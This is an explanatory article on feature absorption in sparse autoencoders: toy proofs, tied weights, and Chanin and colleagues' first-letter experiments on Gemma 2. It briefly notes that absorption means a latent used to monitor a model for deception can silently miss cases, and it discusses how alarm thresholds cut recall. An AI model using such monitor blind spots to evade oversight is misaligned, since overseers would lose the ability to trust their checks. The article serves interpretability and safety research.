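# Compression objectives that suppress general concepts in favor of specific ones

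## Sparse dictionaries, concept hierarchies and code length

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. Each part is a latent, a learned unit that fires on only a small share of inputs. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) examined a sparse autoencoder for Google's language model Gemma 2 and found a latent that seems to detect words starting with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short", even though the model can spell that word. A latent that detects the word "short" fires instead.

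Chanin and colleagues trace the gap to the training objective. Training penalises the autoencoder for having many latents on at once. The latent for "short" can also encode the fact that the word starts with S, so switching on a separate latent for the first letter adds to the penalty without improving the reconstruction. Sparse autoencoders are the best-studied case of a wider pattern, in which a method that describes data economically loses a general concept and keeps only specific instances of it. This matters for the proposed use of latents to monitor a model for bias or deception, because checking the examples where a deception latent fired would not reveal the cases it missed.

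### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, has 768 activations per token at each layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes such lists as rich in information about the model's computations but opaque to a human reader in their raw form.

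The obvious place to look for meaning is the individual neuron, a single entry in such a list. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found that this often fails: in the small model they studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Their explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction of its own. A direction is a fixed recipe across all the neurons (a little more of this one, a little less of that one), and a concept is present to the extent that the activations contain its recipe. Bricken and colleagues therefore wrote an activation vector $x$ as a sum:

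$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

In this sum, $b$ is a constant offset, $d_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th unit, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that unit is active on the input $x$. Ideally, the sum for the token "short" would have a term for starting with S, a term for small size and perhaps a few dozen more, with every other $f_i$ at zero.

Several researchers now doubt that neurons are as polysemantic as this account requires. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are considered separately. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder latents. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, say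 that most interpretability tools still rely on learned features, directions or verbal descriptions. Returning to neurons would not settle whether the general concept or the specific one has its own unit. Cammarata reports that a small image network has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one has separate neurons for specific cars.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder has to find the directions and the strengths without any labels. Its encoder takes the activation vector and computes how strongly each latent fires. Its decoder adds the latents' directions back together to rebuild the vector. In the baseline form given by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*,

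$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

Each latent has one row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$, which holds a weight for every entry of the activation vector. The encoder takes the weighted sum and adds the latent's entry in $b_{\mathrm{enc}}$. The ReLU function then sets negative results to zero, so the latent fires only when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold set by the bias. Each latent also has one column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, its decoder direction, which the decoder multiplies by the latent's activation and adds to the reconstruction. Because the row and column are separate parameters, a latent can fire on one set of inputs and add a direction that means something rather different, and absorption depends on this freedom.

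Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared difference is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, the sum of the activation sizes, times a weight $\lambda$ that the researcher picks. People usually care about L0, the number of active latents. If two latents fire at strengths 3 and 1, L0 is 2 and L1 is 4. L0 changes only in whole steps, so gradient-based training can't optimize it directly and uses L1 instead. However, Gao and colleagues point out that L1 shrinks every positive activation towards zero, including those that ought to be large. An autoencoder could also lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction, by halving all its activations and doubling its decoder directions. The standard design, as *SAEBench* (2025) describes it,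 prevents this by keeping every decoder column at a fixed length.

Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their top-k encoder keeps the $k$ largest latents for each input, sets the rest to zero, and is trained on reconstruction error alone. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) fixes the number of latents only on average over a batch, so some inputs can use more than others. Both schemes still discourage redundant latents, because a latent that repeats what another supplies takes up a limited place that could have been used to reduce the error elsewhere. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in top-k autoencoders too.

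A dictionary's width is its number of latents. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input through a narrow middle layer, whereas a sparse autoencoder usually has a middle layer wider than its input, with nearly all of its latents inactive on any given token. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in a primer in *Position*, give the intuition that a whole dataset may span many concepts while a single sentence or image contains very few. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one of 16 million latents on GPT-4. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses the basic setup of an encoder, a decoder and a two-part loss.

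No term in that loss measures whether a latent matches a concept. Researchers hope that sparse solutions will also be interpretable, and they often are. But Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every point, and that this solution would be uninteresting. Its dictionary would have the lowest L0 that still allows reconstruction, but would contain no general concepts.

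### Parents and children

Chanin and colleagues define a hierarchy by one-way implication. A concept $c$ is a child of a concept $p$, and $p$ is its parent, if $c \Rightarrow p$, meaning that $c$ never occurs without $p$. "Bird" is a child of "animal" because every bird is an animal, though many animals are not birds, and it is a parent of "robin" because every robin is a bird. A child can have several unrelated parents. For example, the word "short" is a child of both "starts with S" and "has five letters". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as a set of examples, so a child is a subset of its parent.

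*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms a little more loosely. It studies images, where a tennis racket only typically implies tennis, because a viewer can be sure of the racket but unsure whether the game is tennis or squash. The strict version is easier to reason about, and spelling satisfies it.

The implication holds between concepts, but it may or may not hold between their latents. Grandien and colleagues require that in a good hierarchical dictionary, the parent's latent is active whenever the child's is. The Gemma autoencoder fails this requirement on "short".

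Wider dictionaries tend to have narrower latents. A general concept that has one latent in a smaller dictionary can be split among several narrower latents in a larger one, which Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. For example, Chanin and colleagues found an autoencoder in which one latent covers words starting with a lowercase "l" and another covers words starting with a capital "L".

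In feature absorption, the dictionary still has a latent for the parent concept, but that latent does not activate on some inputs where the parent is present. On those inputs, a child's latent supplies the parent's direction instead. For example, the decoder column for "short" contains the sum of the directions for "short" and "starts with S", so the reconstruction is no worse when the "starts with S" latent is inactive.

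After a split, anyone who wants all the L words can take both latents and count a word if either one fires. Absorption is harder to repair. The S latent looks like a complete detector, its label doesn't include the exceptions, and the missing words instead activate latents such as "short", which someone interested in initial letters wouldn't think to check. Chanin and colleagues therefore regard absorption as an illusion of interpretability, but splitting as not necessarily a problem, since the pieces are still easy to identify.

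Chanin and colleagues coined the term "absorption" for the loss of a general concept, such as "starts with S", on some of its cases. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later uses the term for nearly the reverse, when a parent and its children, such as fruit and apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction and the specific concepts lose their separate identities.

### Latents as detectors

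One can measure how much a latent misses by treating it as a detector. Precision is the share of the times it fires that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases on which it fires. If a text contains 100 words starting with S, and a latent fires on 80 of them and on 2 other words, its precision is 80/82, about 98%, and its recall is 80%. Researchers often combine the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 88% here.

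Absorption lowers recall but not precision, so it is easy to overlook. Researchers usually label a latent by reading the inputs on which it fires most strongly, and these can't include inputs on which it should have fired but didn't. Gao and colleagues describe a similar problem in automatic labelling. They cite a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", for which an explanation covering every "stop" earned a high score despite being too broad.

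Finding the misses requires an independent check of whether the concept was present. The usual check is a linear probe, a supervised classifier that takes a weighted sum of the model's full activations and predicts that the concept is present when the sum passes a threshold. The weights, one for each entry of the activations, are learned from labelled examples. If the probe classifies "short" as an S word while the S latent is off, the activations contained the information, and the error is in the dictionary, not the model.

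A probe can succeed even if the model does not use the information it picks up. Probes also need labels, so they detect only concepts that somebody thought to label. Peng and colleagues base their case for sparse autoencoders on this second limit. They accept that simple baselines are better at detecting a concept known beforehand, but recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. Absorption is therefore more of a problem than the spelling example suggests, because someone who does not yet know which concept to look for cannot use a probe to find where a latent fails to fire.

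### Description length

Counting active latents is a fairly crude way to measure economy. Information theory counts bits. The minimum description length principle, as set out by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, is to choose the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the number needed to describe the data $D$ with its help. Grünwald illustrates this with a curve through a scatter of points. A straight line takes few bits to write down but leaves large errors, all of which the description has to spell out. A curve that wiggles through every point leaves no errors and takes a great many bits itself. The shortest total usually lies somewhere between them, and for this reason Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*,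 call the principle a formalisation of Occam's razor.

Bits follow from probabilities. The best code spends $-\log_2 P$ bits on an outcome of probability $P$, so common outcomes are cheap and rare ones expensive. For a yes/no variable that comes out "yes" with probability $p$, the average cost is its entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose a latent fires on one token in five. Recording whether it fires, but not how strongly, takes 2.32 bits for each "yes" and 0.32 bits for each "no", an average of about 0.72 bits per token. A fair coin flip takes a full bit because heads and tails are equally likely.

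Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as this kind of two-part code. To transmit a model's activations, one sends the decoder once and then, for every token, the active latents and their strengths. The decoder takes the same number of bits however much data there is, but the total for the latents grows with every token, so on a large dataset the latents make up nearly all of the code length.

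L0 and code length treat a hierarchy differently. L0 counts every latent that fires, even if it was predictable, so an "animal" latent that fires together with "bird" raises the count from one to two. Measured in bits, "animal" adds nothing once "bird" is known to be on, provided the code uses the implication. Neither measure rewards generality itself. Under either one, the best description includes a unit for the general concept only if that unit ·reduces the total for the whole description.

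## A parent and a child concept under a sparsity penalty

When a dictionary covers only two concepts, one can calculate its whole loss by hand. In an appendix, Chanin and colleagues do this for one parent and one child, comparing dictionaries that range from no absorption to complete absorption. All the dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the L1 penalty is lowest when absorption is complete.

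### The proof

Let $f_1$ be the direction of the parent, "animal", and $f_2$ the direction of the child, "bird". These directions are orthogonal unit vectors. Each concept that is present adds its direction to the input with strength 1. Since every bird is an animal, there are three possible inputs: $f_1 + f_2$ for a bird, with probability $p_{11}$; $f_1$ for any other animal, with probability $p_{10}$; and zero if there is no animal. Chanin and colleagues leave out bias terms and assume that all other concepts have their own latents, which don't interfere with these two.

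A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the amount of absorption. It appears in the encoder row of the parent's latent and in the decoder column of the child's latent:

| Latent | Encoder row | Decoder column |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$, each latent detects one concept and adds that concept's direction. At $\delta = 1$, the first latent detects animals other than birds, and the second detects birds but adds the directions of both "bird" and "animal".

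To find a latent's activation, take the dot product of its encoder row with the input and replace a negative result by zero. For an animal that isn't a bird, the parent's latent gets $(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot f_1 = 1$ and the child's latent gets $f_2 \cdot f_1 = 0$. The decoder returns $f_1$, which is correct. For a bird, the parent's latent gets $(f_1 - \delta f_2) \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1 - \delta$ and the child's latent gets 1, so the decoder returns

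$$(1 - \delta)\, f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

The parent's latent supplies $\delta$ less of the "animal" direction, and the child's latent supplies that much more. If there is no animal, both latents are zero. The reconstruction error is therefore zero for every $\delta$.

The penalty does depend on $\delta$. A bird costs $(1 - \delta) + 1 = 2 - \delta$ and any other animal costs 1, so the expected L1 cost is

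$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

Suppose 5% of inputs are birds and 20% are other animals. Without absorption, the cost is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$. Half absorption lowers it to 0.275, and full absorption to 0.25. The slope with respect to $\delta$ is constant at $-p_{11}$, so the penalty pushes gradient descent to increase $\delta$ from the start. L0 would give no such gradient, because a bird has two active latents for every $\delta$ below 1 and one only at $\delta = 1$.

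Absorption reduces the sparsity term by the frequency of the child. The reduction is small for a rare child, but nothing in this set-up counteracts it, so even a very small penalty favours full absorption. Several children can also absorb parts of the same parent. If four kinds of animal each made up 5% of inputs and never appeared together, and other animals made up another 5%, the same algebra would apply to each kind. The sparsity term would fall from 0.45 to 0.25, and the "animal" latent would fire on only one animal in five.

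### Decoder length and other dictionaries

The child's decoder column has length $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, which is about 1.41 at full absorption. Part of the saving in the proof comes from this extra length, which standard autoencoders rule out by fixing the length of every column. Chanin and colleagues do not correct for it, but the correction is short. Divide the child's column by $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$ and multiply its encoder row by the same amount. The reconstruction stays the same, and the cost becomes

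$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

At $\delta = 0$ this is 0.30, as before. At $\delta = 1$ it is $0.05\sqrt{2} + 0.20$, or about 0.271. The penalty still falls throughout as $\delta$ increases from 0 to 1, so absorption still gives a lower penalty, but the reduction is about 0.029 instead of 0.05.

A second limitation is that the proof compares solutions only within one chosen family. Chanin and colleagues fix the form of the encoder and decoder in advance and vary only $\delta$. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the autoencoder learning weights of this form. A quite different dictionary might achieve an even lower loss.

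For decoder columns of length 1, a geometric argument rules this out among dictionaries that reconstruct perfectly. The reconstruction is a sum of steps, one for each active latent, and the length of each step is that latent's activation. The steps can't reach a point farther than their total length, so the L1 penalty for an input is at least the length of the input. That length is 1 for $f_1$ and $\sqrt{2}$ for $f_1 + f_2$, which gives a minimum of $p_{10} + \sqrt{2}\,p_{11}$, the same 0.271. Full absorption reaches this minimum because each of the two non-zero inputs has a latent pointing in its direction.

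The same argument explains why the hierarchy matters. If the bird feature could occur without the animal feature, there would be three non-zero inputs, $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_1 + f_2$, and two latents could not align with all three. The absorbing dictionary would then wrongly add $\delta f_1$ to the reconstruction when the bird feature occurred alone, giving a squared error of $\delta^2$.

A stronger result covers dictionaries that accept some error in return for a lower penalty. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports it from Lionel Levine's research agenda on superposition. It concerns exact sparse coding, in which each input gets the best possible activations instead of those an encoder computes. For two nested concepts, the best dictionary overall has one unit along the parent's direction and one along the joint direction of parent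 and child, scaled to length 1. This is the absorbing solution again, though Plascencia's own experiments with many concepts suggest that training need not reach it.

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain absorption differently. Their basic loss is reconstruction error with no L1 term, and an activation function keeps the latents sparse. They study partial minima, where training can get stuck because changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't lower the loss. In their example, the parent concept "dog" consists of four breeds. They prove that if one latent can respond to all four breeds, there is also an arrangement in which one latent responds only to border collies and another only to the remaining three breeds. They connect such arrangements with partial minima.

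The two accounts differ on whether better optimization could reduce absorption. Tang and colleagues describe absorption as a trap with a higher loss than the best solution, so better training might escape it. In the proof by Chanin and colleagues, the absorbing solution has the lowest loss, so better training would only reach it more reliably. Tang and colleagues show that traps exist, but not that training usually ends in one. Both mechanisms could operate in the same autoencoder.

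### Four concepts in fifty dimensions

Chanin and colleagues also trained small autoencoders on artificial data, where they knew the true concepts. They gave four concepts random orthogonal directions in a 50-dimensional space. The first concept was present in 25% of inputs and the other three in 5% each, always at strength 1. The task was about as easy as it can be, since the directions were orthogonal and the dictionary had four latents, one for each concept. Training used 100 million inputs.

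When the four concepts occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. Each latent's decoder column matched one concept's true direction, and its encoder detected only that concept.

Chanin and colleagues then changed only the second concept, making it occur only with the first, though still in 5% of inputs. As in the worked example above, parent and child occurred together in 5% of inputs and the parent alone in 20%. The trained autoencoder showed the pattern in the proof. The parent's latent kept the correct decoder direction, but its encoder acquired a negative component for the child, and it stayed off whenever the child was present. The child's latent detected only the child and added both the parent and child directions. The two unrelated concepts kept their correct latents.

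The first latent detects the parent with perfect precision but 80% recall, because it misses the 5 out of 25 parent inputs that also contain the child. Inspecting only its decoder direction would not reveal this error.

The comparison is convincing evidence that co-occurrence causes absorption, because only the co-occurrence changed between the runs. It is weaker evidence of how often absorption occurs in practice, because a parent with a single child, fixed strengths and no overlapping directions is an unusually simple case. Some of the further experiments relax these conditions.

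*Feature Hedging*, a follow-up by Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), includes a version with three children. The parent occurs in 25% of inputs, and each child occurs in 15% of those inputs. In a standard autoencoder, the parent's encoder row had a negative component for all three children. The children can occur together here, which the simple proof does not allow for. If two children's latents had fully absorbed the parent, the reconstruction of an input with both would include the parent's direction twice, and the parent's latent could not subtract the excess because activations cannot be negative. Complete absorption should therefore cause more reconstruction error when children overlap.

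### Partial absorption

In a real model, "animal" probably isn't present at exactly the same strength every time. Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary around 1 and found what they call partial absorption. The parent's latent still fired when the child was present, but very weakly, and below a certain strength it did not fire at all. In another run, they returned to fixed strengths and let the child occur without the parent in 5% of its appearances. They report these sample activations:

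| Run | Parent's true strength | Child's true strength | Parent's latent | Child's latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent's strength varies | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |
| Child sometimes occurs alone | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.05 |
| | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.95 |

The first run fits the formulas above closely. With decoder columns of length 1, the child's latent should have an activation of $\sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$, so an activation of 1.27 implies a $\delta$ of about 0.78. The parent's latent then has to supply the remainder, which is $1.00 - 0.78 = 0.22$ in the second row and $0.90 - 0.78 = 0.12$ in the third. In the fourth row, the parent's true strength of 0.75 is below 0.78, and its latent is off.

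Absorption stays below 1 here because the child's latent adds a fixed amount of the parent with every unit of the child. Chanin and colleagues describe the weak firing of the parent's latent as a correction that adds back what is missing. The parent's latent can add its direction but not subtract it, so it can't correct an overshoot. If the child's latent added the full amount of the parent, it would overshoot whenever the parent's strength was below 1. At 0.78, it overshoots only when the parent is unusually weak.

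Partial absorption makes a monitor's recall depend on its alarm threshold. A monitor that counts every non-zero activation would catch the cases at 0.22 and 0.12. A threshold of 0.5, which might seem sensible for a latent that normally fires at 1.00, would miss both, even though the parent concept is present at full strength in the first.

The second run shows that absorption doesn't need a perfect hierarchy. The parent's latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when the child was also present, which corresponds to a $\delta$ of about a third. A lone child is now reconstructed less accurately, because its latent adds roughly 0.3 of the parent's direction where there is no parent. Some absorption still lowers the total loss, because the error on lone children grows with the square of $\delta$, while the reduction in the penalty grows roughly in proportion to $\delta$ and is therefore larger when $\delta$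 is small. The amount of absorption depends on the weight of the penalty. In a similar toy run, raising this weight from 0.005 to 0.02 switched the parent's latent off entirely when both concepts were present.

The 95% result suggests that the parent can be weakened even when the child sometimes appears without it, as a tennis racket occasionally appears without tennis. Mere correlation is much less of a problem. When Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso used a child that appeared in 20% of cases with the parent and 10% of cases without it, a dictionary with a latent for each concept learned both correctly.

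### A fixed number of latents

Top-k autoencoders have no L1 penalty, so the proof doesn't apply to them directly. Chanin and colleagues tested the batch version, which fixes the average number of active latents, on 12 orthogonal concepts. The parent was present in 40% of inputs and the child in 60% of those. Each of the other ten concepts occurred independently in 15% of inputs. With $k = 2$, the latents for the parent and child again showed a clear pattern of absorption. (One caption gives $k = 12$, but that would hardly limit a dictionary for 12 concepts.)

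An input contains $0.40 + 0.24 + 10 \times 0.15 = 2.14$ concepts on average. A dictionary with a separate latent for each concept would need an average of 2.14 active latents per input, which exceeds its limit of 2, so it would have to leave some concepts out of the reconstruction. Full absorption turns off the parent's latent on the 24% of inputs that contain the child, which reduces the average to 1.90. The dictionary can then reconstruct every concept within its limit, so absorption lowers the reconstruction error itself.

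This experiment is harder to interpret than the ones with an L1 penalty, because the limit $k$ was slightly too low for the data. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves that if $k is smaller than the number of concepts present, a dictionary with one pure latent per concept isn't a local minimum of the error, and training pushes latents to mix concepts whether or not they form a hierarchy. This could explain some of the mixing in the 12-concept test. Repeating the test with $k = 3$ would help separate this effect from absorption, although a looser limit would also reduce the incentive to absorb.

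### Tied weights

Absorption depends on a latent's encoder and decoder being free to differ. An obvious countermeasure is to tie the weights, so that each latent uses one vector for both its encoder row and its decoder column.

Suppose a tied "animal" latent had the vector $f_1 - f_2$, so that it did not fire on birds. When it fired on a dog, it would subtract "bird" from the reconstruction, and another latent would have to cancel this out. If the vector were $f_1$ instead, the dot product would be 1 for both a dog and a bird, so no bias could make the latent fire on one but not the other.

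In the four-concept experiment, tying the weights removed absorption, and the autoencoder recovered the true directions of both parent and child. Tying the weights also worked in a harder test with ten concepts in nine dimensions, where the directions had to overlap, with cosine similarities of about 0.1 in magnitude. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) An untied autoencoder still absorbed the parent in this test. The tied one recovered every direction, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

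This disadvantage comes from interference. When two directions overlap, an encoder that uses the first one also responds a little to the second. An untied encoder can tilt its row away from the second direction without moving the decoder column, but a tied encoder can't. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found evidence of this tilting in trained dictionaries. The more closely a latent's direction resembled another latent's, the less its encoder resembled its decoder. The paper gives this as a reason to leave the weights untied.

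Tying does not guarantee the right latents even when the parent and child directions don't overlap. A tied dictionary with the vectors $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ perfectly reconstructs both the parent alone and the parent with the child, with an L1 penalty of $\sqrt{2}$ in each case. If the child is present in a share $q$ of the parent's cases, the true directions have an average penalty of $1 + q$. This is lower than $\sqrt{2}$ at $q = 0.2$, the value used in all of these toy tests, but higher once $q$ exceeds $\sqrt{2} - 1$, or about 41%. In the alternative dictionary, one latent fires on every animal, more strongly for birds, and the other fires only on animals that aren't birds, so no latent fires only on birds.

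A dictionary that is too narrow also causes problems. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso calculated the loss of a tied autoencoder with a single latent, for data in which the parent occurs alone in 30% of inputs and together with the child in another 10%. The loss is lowest when the latent's direction is a mixture of the parent's and the child's, about 17 degrees away from the parent's. The sparsity penalty doesn't move this optimum. They call such mixing feature hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error.

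In autoencoders trained on real language models, a latent's encoder and decoder directions differ considerably, which tying would prevent. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared the two in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2. For the 9-billion-parameter model, the average cosine similarity between them was about 0.8, dropping to about 0.55 in early layers. It was lower still in a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1. Complete absorption of one parent by one child gives a similarity of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, in both latents. The averages don't measure absorption, though, because an encoder that tilts away from its neighbours lowers them too.

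## First-letter features in Gemma 2

Chanin and colleagues used spelling to measure absorption in real dictionaries because they needed concepts whose presence they could check on every input. A token's first letter is visible in the token itself, so every word in the vocabulary has a correct label. The task also provides 26 parent concepts, from "starts with A" to "starts with Z", each with many possible children among the words that begin with that letter.

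### Prompt and probes

Chanin and colleagues ran most of their tests on Gemma 2 2B, using tokens made of English letters with or without a leading space. Each prompt gave the model solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:", which the model should complete with "D". With ten examples in the prompt, Gemma did this accurately for tokens of every length, although its accuracy at spelling out whole tokens fell as they got longer. This check was necessary because a dictionary can't be expected to contain information that the model lacks.

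They recorded residual stream activations at the word itself ("dog"), not at the end of the prompt. The residual stream is the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. They trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and kept the other 20% for testing. They then ran the activations through every Gemma Scope residual stream autoencoder with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

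For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder row was best aligned with the probe. Usually one latent, or at most a couple, stood out. Selecting latents by training a probe that could use only one gave nearly identical results. None of the autoencoders matched the probes' F1 score, but that alone isn't evidence of absorption, since the probes were trained on labels for exactly this task and could use all of the activations.

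### The word "short"

The clearest example comes from an autoencoder at layer 3 with 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a prompt with a series of S words, it fired on every one except "short". Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants, fired on that word instead.

The decoder direction of latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of that of latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 does on other S words. A latent's contribution along a direction is its activation multiplied by its alignment with that direction, so the two latents contribute about equally along the S probe direction. Someone looking only at the decoder direction could dismiss a similarity of 0.12 as noise.

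To find out whether the model used this contribution, Chanin and colleagues ablated individual latents: they set a latent's activation to zero and let the rest of the model run. They measured the effect on

$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25} \sum_{l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the model's raw score for answering with the letter $l$, and $y$ is the correct letter. They also added the autoencoder's reconstruction error back in, so that the ablation was the only change to the model. Ablating latent 1085 lowered $m$ by more than 6. The effects of all the other latents were well below 0.5.

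Latent 1085 presumably also carries the meaning of "short", so the first ablation might have had its effect by removing information about which word to spell. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the component along the probe direction from latent 1085 and repeated the ablation. The second ablation had no significant effect, so that component accounts for the first result.

Latent 1085 is part of the dictionary, not part of Gemma. Ablating it subtracts a vector from Gemma's activations, and the experiment shows that Gemma uses the S direction in that vector to name the letter. But it is the dictionary that combines this direction with "short", so the ablation is not evidence that Gemma stores the letter and the word together.

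In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and setting another letter's latent to its usual strength. On average, this worked fairly well in the best autoencoders, at layers 7 to 9, but it worked completely for some tokens and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern if the unaffected tokens got their letter from other latents, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

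### Upper-case and lower-case L

Chanin and colleagues detect harmless splits, such as the one between lower-case and capital L, by training a probe on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They count an extra latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent noticeably raised it. By this measure, splitting was more common at lower L0.

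The same search can't repair the S latent. Adding latent 1085 would recover only the variants of one word, far too few to raise F1 by 0.03.

### The absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues measured absorption across whole dictionaries as follows:

1. For each letter, find its main latent and any latents that count as splits.
2. Collect the test tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all of these latents are off. If there are more than 200 for a letter, take a random sample of 200 and estimate the total from it.
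3. On each of these tokens, estimate the ablation effect of every latent. They used integrated gradients, a faster approximation that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input.
4. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the runner-up's by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

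$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed tokens}}{\text{number of tokens the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Suppose the probe correctly classifies 1,000 words that start with S. The S latents are off on 150 of them, and a single other latent clearly takes over on 90 of those 150. The absorption rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The other 60 words are misses but don't count as absorption.

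Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, but the exact values seem to matter little. They found that any F1 threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 would detect splits well, and that any similarity threshold up to 0.05 and any lead between 0.5 and 3.0 would detect absorption well. The similarity threshold is mostly there to avoid running compute-intensive ablations on latents obviously unrelated to the letter.

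The metric stops working after layer 17. Around layer 18, Gemma's attention copies the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to produce the answer. After that, ablating a latent at the word has almost no effect, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. Chanin and colleagues expect absorption to continue in the later layers, but their method can't detect it there.

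The metric probably undercounts absorption in the earlier layers. It leaves out tokens on which several latents share the letter direction, because none of them has a clear lead, and cases of partial absorption, as in the toy run where the parent's latent still fired at 0.22. Chanin and colleagues accepted the undercount because they mainly wanted to show that absorption exists and affects the model's output.

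### Partial and shared absorption

*SAEBench*, a benchmark Chanin helped build, replaced the ablation test with a comparison of contributions along the probe direction, which made the metric usable at every layer. Manual inspection had also shown that most cases of absorption in some autoencoders were partial or shared between latents, so the original metric would have missed them.

Let $M$ be the amount of the letter direction that the letter's main latents supply on a token, including any splits, and let $A$ be the amount that other latents supply. If $M$ is less than the amount in the model's own activations, the token's score is

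$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is zero. The dictionary's absorption score is the average score over all test tokens that the probe classifies correctly. For "short", $M$ is zero and the score is 1. In the toy run, the parent's latent supplies 0.22 and the child's latent 0.78, so the score is 0.78.

This version may instead overestimate absorption. Its definition can set a minimum alignment with the probe, a minimum contribution from the absorbing latents and a maximum number of them, but the published settings effectively switch off all three limits. Any active latent that points slightly towards the letter therefore adds to $A$, while latents that point slightly away don't reduce it. When dozens of latents are active, these accidental overlaps could add up. This makes the scores more useful for comparing dictionaries than for estimating how many words a letter latent misses.

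### Width and L0

Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, which fits the mechanism. A wider dictionary has room for latents as specific as "short", and a tighter limit on active latents increases the benefit of leaving the letter's latent off. The layer made no obvious difference, but the rates for individual letters varied widely between autoencoders.

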